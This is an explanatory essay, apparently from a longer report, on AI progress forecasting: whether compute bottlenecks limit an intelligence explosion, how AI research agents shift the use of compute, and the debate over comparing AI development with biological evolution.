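| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
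|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements. In the row for 0.5, hiring more researchers can never raise research effort above twice its starting value, because they run out of experiments to learn from.

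Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their baseline model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. A second model of the same data gave −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make the two inputs nearly perfect complements.

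The models give different results because they measure compute differently. The baseline counts raw operations. These became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of them per employee, as we would expect if chips can replace people. The second model counts experiments as large as the company's main training runs, and the price of these rose faster than wages. If operations become ten times cheaper while the main runs become a hundred times larger, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that they couldn't manage with fewer.

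The second model fits the intuition that a company training larger models needs larger experiments, but its data are worse. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggests that the ratio can change considerably within a year.

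They offer one argument against the baseline. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate, but it changes it enormously. This test is less informative than it seems, because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the two rise and fall together by construction.

The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With data only from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. When compute prices are calculated differently, it is 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. The second model gave values near or below zero in every variation, but this consistency is only weak support for its result because nearly all the variations share the assumption about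 research compute.

Researchers can also get more out of each unit of compute by learning from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the compute for one large experiment can run a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed. If better researchers could keep increasing it, they would get much more from the same compute than the second model implies. But small tests underestimate improvements that help mainly at large scale, which limits how far the advantage can grow.

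A low elasticity (σ) in today's laboratories would still be weak evidence about searches that use only compute or only researchers. When σ is 1 or below, the formula predicts no progress without researchers, yet natural selection produced intelligence without any. Enough trials could therefore replace thought completely in at least one search, though nobody has a comparable example of thought completely replacing trials. If compute and labour are complements, researchers can save a great deal of computation compared with blind search, but they will eventually need more experiments to make further progress.

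### When AI agents do the research

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own for minutes or hours, now do part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day to run coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. That comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 a day. Agents worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had worked less than the staff. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending has recently doubled roughly every month.

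OpenAI reported these numbers about itself, and they measure how much the agents worked rather than how much they discovered. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company notes that it had much more compute by then. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. A person had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than one might infer from these figures, because the work that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

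When agents do the research, labour and experiments compete for the same chips. Suppose a laboratory splits its compute evenly between running agents and running experiments, and agents then need only a hundredth of the compute to do the same work. Under the formula above, with equal weights, the best new split depends heavily on the elasticity, σ. If σ is 2, the laboratory should devote 99% of its compute to agents, and its research effort will rise about 50-fold. If σ is 0.5, it should devote 91% to experiments, and its effort will rise only 3.3-fold. In that case, even if agents needed almost no compute, effort could not exceed four times its original level.

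Over the next few years, the way companies divide their compute between experiments and work done by their models could therefore provide better evidence about σ than past wages do. Published accounts don't yet separate the two uses. For instance, Anthropic's figure for training, research and internal use includes both experiments and the work its models do for its staff.

Security restrictions at OpenAI provide weak evidence that compute is already scarce. In August 2026, the company limited its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the chips assigned to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers offset about 85% of the decline by moving capacity to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. However, this is one week at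 one company, and researchers may use spare chips for work of little value simply because they are available.

Whitfill and Wu work out what the elasticity implies if AI can replace human researchers entirely while the number of chips stays the same. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ

where F is research effort. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. If compute and labour are substitutes, this process accelerates without limit whenever φ + λ is greater than 1. If they are complements, the shortage of experiments puts a limit on F, and φ alone must be greater than 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, progress would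 explode in the first case and not in the second. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced the same explosion without AI.

Later models include other bottlenecks but do not resolve this one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats four possible bottlenecks separately: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute and examines only how well AI labour can replace human labour when research tasks depend on one another.

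If a project takes people ten days and AI can do nine days of that work almost instantly, people still need one day for the rest, so the project is at most ten times faster. Running more agents doesn't shorten that day. If the agents could also do half of the remaining work, the project would be up to twenty times faster. Once people are the bottleneck, making agents cheaper speeds up research less than making them able to do more kinds of work.

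There may also be a limit on how many agents can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that standard models wrongly assume a developer can divide research among any number of workers. In those models, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. If λ is 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell thinks the difficulty of dividing a problem, coordinating the workers and combining their results could delay or prevent such an acceleration. An experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it, even if the laboratory has spare chips and agents.

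## Is evolution the right thing to compare researchers with?

The claim that researchers search a million times more efficiently than natural selection assumes that both do the same job. Some critics disagree, and think the two work so differently that the computation evolution used is almost no guide to what researchers will need. Others accept a comparison between evolution and AI development but think forecasters have matched the parts wrongly, for example by comparing evolution with researchers instead of with a training run.

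### Yudkowsky's 20-watt brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case against the comparison. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents imaginary conversations with forecasters, including Moravec in 1988 and Open Philanthropy in 2020. In another, set in about 2006, an unnamed person on the internet has added up the computation of all brains before modern humans and got roughly 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's figure.

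Yudkowsky's main example is energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't tell us how much power a general AI will need or when one will arrive, because we know that brains and computers use energy in different ways. Brains turn food into a chemical fuel and use it to pump ions in and out of nerve cells, while chips switch electric currents. Yudkowsky thinks comparisons of computation are just as useless, and that this is less obvious only because nobody knows in detail how brains use their operations or how the first general AI will use its own. He expects people who invent and test architectures to use computation "so utterly differently from evolution" that comparing the totals is pointless.

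He gives one example of such a difference. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about a hundred steps, one after another, in the time it needs to recognise something. It makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence every second. It can imitate a thousand simultaneous operations by doing them in turn, but a thousand slow processors can't generally speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the last. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations should therefore take a computer far fewer. Today's neural networks make little use of this advantage, because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which developers run on chips that perform thousands of operations at once.

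The argument about timing doesn't depend on that example. According to Yudkowsky, the date of general AI depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know, and how much computation a general AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no graph of the other two. Evolution provides a single data point, for a process that had no knowledge.

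He also suspects that the biology has little influence on the forecasts. Moravec's 1988 book gave a date of 2010, and in 2001 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023. Open Philanthropy's median in 2020 was about 2050. These forecasters measured different things, but their dates were all 22 to 30 years away, close to the thirty years that the writer Charles Platt had noticed in earlier forecasts. Karnofsky replied that "a few decades" had been a good range to predict, given when he and Yudkowsky now expect AI to arrive. That is a reasonable defence of the dates, but it doesn't show that the biological calculations produced them.

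### What Karnofsky defends

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts many of the criticisms. He agrees that Cotra's method treats transformative AI as the result of one enormous brute-force training run and computation as the only major obstacle. He expects neither to be true. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's method leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter.

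Karnofsky uses the anchors to decide how surprised he should be if transformative AI doesn't arrive by a given date. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 developers will be able to afford about the largest training runs that anyone could argue they need, and they will have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He would be mildly surprised if they still hadn't built transformative AI by then. Normally he would put the probability that they succeed at 60–65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks people who predict transformative AI bear some burden of proof. He raises the probability to two thirds for 2100, when developers could afford as many operations as all animals in history performed.

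In a separate reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky defended the comparison, arguing that it can be reasonable to guess that one process will need no more computation than another even if the two are very different. He saw good reason to believe that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, but less reason to think they can use power as efficiently as a brain.

He also wrote that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if, among other conditions, AI systems had only just come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use. The 20-watt argument is weak on this point because computers passed 20 watts decades ago, and supplying more electricity did not make them more intelligent. By contrast, developers have repeatedly made neural networks more capable by using more computation to train larger ones for longer. This makes computation a much less arbitrary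 basis for comparison than watts, though it doesn't show that brains and machines need similar amounts of it.

A bound may still be too loose to be useful. In the discussion of Karnofsky's reply, one critic thought nothing would change if evolution had used 10^60 FLOP instead of 10^43. Another participant disagreed. Suppose we know only that the requirement lies between today's largest training runs and the upper limit, and we spread our probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in that range. Four more orders of magnitude of computation would then give a 20% chance of success if the range spans 20 orders of magnitude, but only 10% if it spans 40.

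The critic answered that a limit on evolutionary search does not apply to neural networks, which might stop improving however large they became. He is right that the limit guarantees nothing about neural networks, but it is meant to apply to the least compute-intensive method researchers can find, and they could in principle fall back on evolutionary search. A better objection is that an even spread makes sense only for someone who has no other evidence. Forecasters now know a great deal about what AI systems can do after training runs of different sizes, and that evidence should count for more than the distance to a doubtful limit.

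### Two bad anchors

Yudkowsky let his imaginary opponents point out an inconsistency in his own position. He had called Open Philanthropy's estimate irrelevant and also predictably too high. But the estimate is informative as a rough upper limit if the brute-force method would work, and the real requirement could be higher if it wouldn't. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that". He replied that we can learn very little from the biological estimate, and that he expected AI sooner for other reasons.

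He also offered what he considered a less bad version of the method. Researchers in 1960 knew so little that, with an unlimited computer, their quickest way to general AI might have been an evolutionary tournament of about 10^43 operations. Gradient descent has since lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, towards the computation of a single brain, and further discoveries should bring it closer still. He called this a spectrum "between two bad anchors".

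Cotra did something very close to this with her lifetime and evolution anchors and her yearly allowance for algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky's version differs mainly in emphasis, because he expects a few large jumps and doubts that anyone can predict when they will come. He recommends it only to people who insist on using biology. Still, it suggests that the disagreement is more about whether anyone can estimate how far researchers have moved from evolution's total than about whether that total can serve as a starting point.

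### Do researchers follow evolution's path?

Adam Shimi, defending Yudkowsky in the same discussion, described evolution and human research as two paths through a space of possible designs. To predict the length of one path from the other, a forecaster has to show that they are connected. Shimi thought Karnofsky had assumed that researchers were heading for the same place as evolution, by the same path or a faster one.

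Jacob Cannell replied that two different paths were hardly surprising, because even evolution would take a different path if it ran again from slightly different conditions. He thought the paths were strongly correlated, since researchers know about the brain and partly copy it. DeepMind, for example, has explicitly drawn on neuroscience. He argued that a search that reverse-engineers the result of another reaches the same endpoint whatever route it takes. Shimi answered that reverse engineering relies heavily on human insight and is nothing like what evolution did.

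Both are right, but about different quantities. If researchers end up with a design like the brain's, the brain's computation is a good guide to what their system will need while it learns and runs, which supports the lifetime anchor. This doesn't support the evolution anchor, because people copy a design to avoid repeating the search that produced it. Cannell's reply therefore makes biology more relevant to the inner loop but weakens any link between the two outer loops.

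It is also unclear how much researchers have copied from nature. Convolution, the method behind many image classifiers, came partly from studies of the visual cortex. But many engineers borrow only a general idea from nature. Byrnes observes that the builders of flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics, tried things out and used whatever tools they had. The Transformer did not begin as a model of the brain, although the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares it to a piece of cortical tissue because it can learn patterns in text, sound or video. Such similarities are mostly loose analogies so far, but if they are real, they are better evidence for Cannell than deliberate copying would be, since they would mean that the problem itself leads designers to similar solutions.

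Shimi and Cannell also disagreed about how wasteful brains are. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, and he took this as one sign that its software must be inefficient too. Cannell considered the energy figure almost certainly wrong. Other participants objected that the relevant measure is the number of operations, and that a system can waste energy without wasting operations. The inference from energy to software is weak, and it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own warning that watts are no guide to computation. His better argument for inefficient software is that evolution has had far longer to refine nerve cells than to refine general intelligence.

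### What happened after 2021

Yudkowsky expected general AI earlier than Open Philanthropy did, and so far he looks right. Alexander gave Cotra's median as 2052 in his earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, and in his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten he called a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

His reasons have held up less well. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, enlarged to the size Cotra gave for a brain and trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has tested this by training a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, but far smaller Transformers, still trained by gradient descent, now complete tasks that take skilled people hours. Karnofsky's view better described the next five years. He didn't expect the exact GPT architecture to produce transformative AI either, but said that "something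 not too far off would be a strong contender".

However, developers have changed how they train these networks. After pretraining a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, they use reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts at problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, roughly divided the period into two ages in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many different ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies scaled up a method they already knew would work. He thought another age of research was beginning, because the supply of text is finite and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

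Whether reinforcement learning on top of a language model counts as a new paradigm depends on the definition. It uses the same architecture and gradient descent, but the feedback comes from the model's own attempts instead of human text. For Cotra's forecast, the definition matters less than the size of the reduction in computation. Yudkowsky wrote that even a fairly small shift within deep learning would invalidate her calculation if it cut the computation needed by more than half in two years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms have improved about threefold a year, or ninefold in two years, which is well above that threshold. But forecasters could correct for this by changing one number in her model, as Crox did, without giving up the comparison with biology.

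Yudkowsky's example of such a shift was the mixture of experts, a network divided into parts, only a few of which process each piece of text. He guessed that it would not succeed, but it has since become common in large language models. Kimi K2, for instance, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion of them at a time. Yudkowsky was still right to expect that developers would find ways to use a large network with less computation.

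Yudkowsky was also right that better knowledge does more than reduce the computation needed. Cotra's assumption that algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years implies a gain of about fifty times between 2006 and 2021. If that gain applied uniformly, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with fifty times as much computation. They could not have done so, because deep networks did not yet work. He points out that the winning entry for a large machine-learning prize in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. Its makers would have preferred a single larger model, but nobody knew how to get steadily better results by making one model larger.

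Cannell thought this was the best part of Yudkowsky's case, because he believed Cotra gave too much weight to enlarging existing models and too little to changes in how performance grows with size. Later evidence that major improvements save more compute at larger scales supports both Cannell and Yudkowsky. It also makes "orders of magnitude saved" harder to interpret, because the figure depends on the size of the training run.

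### Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution?

The objection about mismatched loops is easier to settle, since it is partly about which stages of the two processes to compare. Writers have proposed several ways to match the history of intelligence with the development of a language model.

| Proposed by | What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a lifetime | What researchers replace | Computation to compare with 10^41 FLOP |
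|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Engineers writing the source code | The training run | Natural selection as designer | All the experiments that led to the code |
| Pope | Setting the conditions for learning | Gradient descent in the training run | Natural selection's choice of those conditions | Trial runs used to choose the conditions |
| Karpathy | Pretraining on human text | Later training, and learning within a conversation | Little directly, because imitation replaces natural selection | The pretraining run |
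| Sutskever | Pretraining, in part | Pretraining, in part | Whatever pretraining doesn't supply | The pretraining run, counted once |

Byrnes compares the genome to source code and a child's learning to running that code. In his comparison, engineers take the place of natural selection. The genome's small size supports the comparison, because the genome can hold a program that learns but not everything an adult knows.

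Pope's version draws nearly the same comparison. Evolution set up the conditions in which animals learn, and gradient descent corresponds to the learning an animal does during its life. He stresses that, before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and the next generation inherited only a slightly different starting point. Developers, however, can keep a trained network and build on it.

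Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, draws the analogy differently. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a crude but practical substitute for it. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built that ability into its brain. "We're not going to do evolution, because I don't know how to do that," he said. Instead, developers get a capable starting point by training models to imitate documents from the internet.

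His experience at OpenAI shows why the starting point matters. He worked on a program that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked almost at random, so it earned rewards too rarely to learn anything. Developers now train such programs successfully by starting with a language model that can already interpret much of what is on the page.

Patel objected that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than knowledge itself, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks the network also develops ways of solving problems during pretraining, including the ability to learn from examples within a conversation. He suspects that the facts hinder the network, and he would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

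Byrnes had pointed out a related problem in 2021. If a network starts a task already understanding the subject, training puts less pressure on it to become good at learning. Evolution avoided this because the genome was too small to hold much knowledge, so animals had to learn. Language models still developed some ability to learn within a conversation. But Karpathy complains that they don't remember afterwards what a user has told them, which makes a conversation a poor counterpart to a human lifetime.

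Sutskever told Patel that pretraining resembles both evolution and the first years of a person's life, and is meant to serve as both. He also said he didn't think it had a human counterpart, since a teenager has seen only a tiny fraction of the data but understands it more deeply. This seems the most accurate description of pretraining, although it is the least convenient for a forecaster who wants to compare two numbers.

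### One training run, counted two ways

The choice of mapping can reverse what a training run appears to show. Patel mentions the version of Meta's language model Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and backpropagation raises this to about six. Pretraining therefore took roughly:

6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

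Byrnes and Pope would treat this run as equivalent to a human lifetime. It used about six times the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing and far more language than any child hears, yet the model still couldn't do everything an adult can. If they're right, researchers have designed a much worse learner than evolution did.

The Llama 3 training run is then not evidence of how efficiently researchers searched for the design. Their efficiency depends on the compute used in the experiments behind Llama 3, including other people's work on Transformers and optimizers. Nobody has added up this compute, but it must be below 2 × 10^30 FLOP, the ceiling for all the world's AI chips. That ceiling is nearly eleven orders of magnitude less than evolution's total.

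Now suppose the same training run corresponds to evolution. It used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude less than evolution's 10^41, which makes researchers look extremely good at searching. But a lifetime then corresponds to a conversation, which is too short to be expected to produce the equivalent of an educated adult. Processing 10,000 tokens takes this model about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, which a brain performs in about a second and a half on Cotra's figures.

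The size of the model's weights also counts against this reading. At two bytes per parameter, they are 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the size of the human genome. A search that can pass on that much information can store facts directly, which natural selection could not do.

Neither ratio measures compute saved in the search for human-level intelligence, because Llama 3 didn't have it. A forecaster who treats pretraining as a lifetime, and so concludes that developers need only about 10^24 FLOP, can't also count that run as a replacement for evolution's 10^41 FLOP, because that would use the run twice. The developer's total compute is the training run plus the experiments under every mapping.

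Byrnes's and Pope's mappings are more useful for estimating that compute total, because they treat the experiments and the training run separately. Karpathy's is more useful for explaining where the model's abilities came from. His description of language models as "ghosts" that mimic people leads to a more serious objection to the whole comparison.

### What developers inherit from human text

Developers can train AI on trillions of words written by intelligent beings, whereas evolution had no examples of intelligence to imitate. Sutskever described the text used in pretraining as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". It includes arguments and corrections as well as facts, so a network that learns to predict it also learns something about how people think. If developers need less computation than evolution did, part of the reason may be that they are copying the results of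 evolution's search.

We can roughly estimate how much computation went into producing the text. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had used the 10^24 FLOP of a full upbringing, human brains would have performed 10^35 FLOP in total. This is too high, since many people died in childhood and most wrote nothing that survives. But if we count all of it as part of developers' computation, their advantage over evolution shrinks from nearly eleven orders of magnitude to six.

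If we also count the evolution of the writers' brains, the developers' advantage disappears, because they start with the full 10^41 FLOP and add about a fifty-billionth more. It would still be unfair to conclude that they saved nothing, just as a student who learns calculus from a textbook does contribute to her own education. But we also wouldn't compare the months she took with the centuries that mathematicians needed and conclude that she was hundreds of times better at discovering mathematics.

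Developers also have the advantage of an existing culture. Byrnes notes that early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing. They had to get past this before culture could accumulate, which may help explain why technological civilisation took so long. A developer can give a new learning algorithm a library of human writing from the start. Some of the time and computation that evolution used may therefore have passed before there was a culture to learn from, and a better learning algorithm would not have shortened that period.

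Inheritance doesn't explain every saving. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games, and soon surpassed the best players. EfficientZero and DiscoRL also learned from games, not from human text. These programs still relied on human knowledge, because people supplied their learning methods or a framework for finding them, but they had no examples of good play to copy. They learned using a simulator that took little compute to run and showed immediately whether they had won. We have much less evidence of savings without human examples in subjects such as management or medicine, where no such simulator exists.

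### Counting only the cost from here on

A forecaster can reply that none of this matters for the forecast date, because evolution has already produced the researchers' brains and people have already written the text. A company deciding whether it can afford a training run only has to pay for the computation, people and data it still needs.

This reply is correct, so inheritance is not an objection to counting only what developers will spend. But the reply doesn't justify assuming that developers will save as much where human text is no help as they did by using it.

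The distinction becomes important if existing human work no longer gives models enough to imitate. Sutskever said that pretraining would eventually exhaust the available data, and Karpathy finds that AI agents do poorly on tasks unlike what is already on the internet. In that case, developers can't get all of the remaining progress from imitation, and they need new data or methods that learn more from each experience.

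Text may also lack some of what evolution provided. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could still solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever inferred that emotions may help people judge whether things are going well long before the final outcome. A network might learn an equivalent from human writing, but he wasn't certain that it would. If it can't, researchers will still have to do that part of evolution's work, by designing the ability themselves or searching for it.

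Training future AI systems will also require suitable data and environments, which forecasters don't count in FLOP. In the discussion of his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky called this requirement one of the most compelling objections to Cotra's report, stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. Natural selection took place in an environment that already existed, but developers have to build one for each skill that models don't learn well from text. According to Sutskever, AI companies now have whole teams that build these environments.

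One participant thought money would solve the problem. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to produce data and environments. A language researcher answered that this works for tasks such as translation, where it is clear what good examples look like. For harder tasks, people may not know which examples would teach the skill or how to score an attempt. More computation can't supply the missing score, so a forecast of the resources still needed has to include the time researchers will take to work out what to reward.
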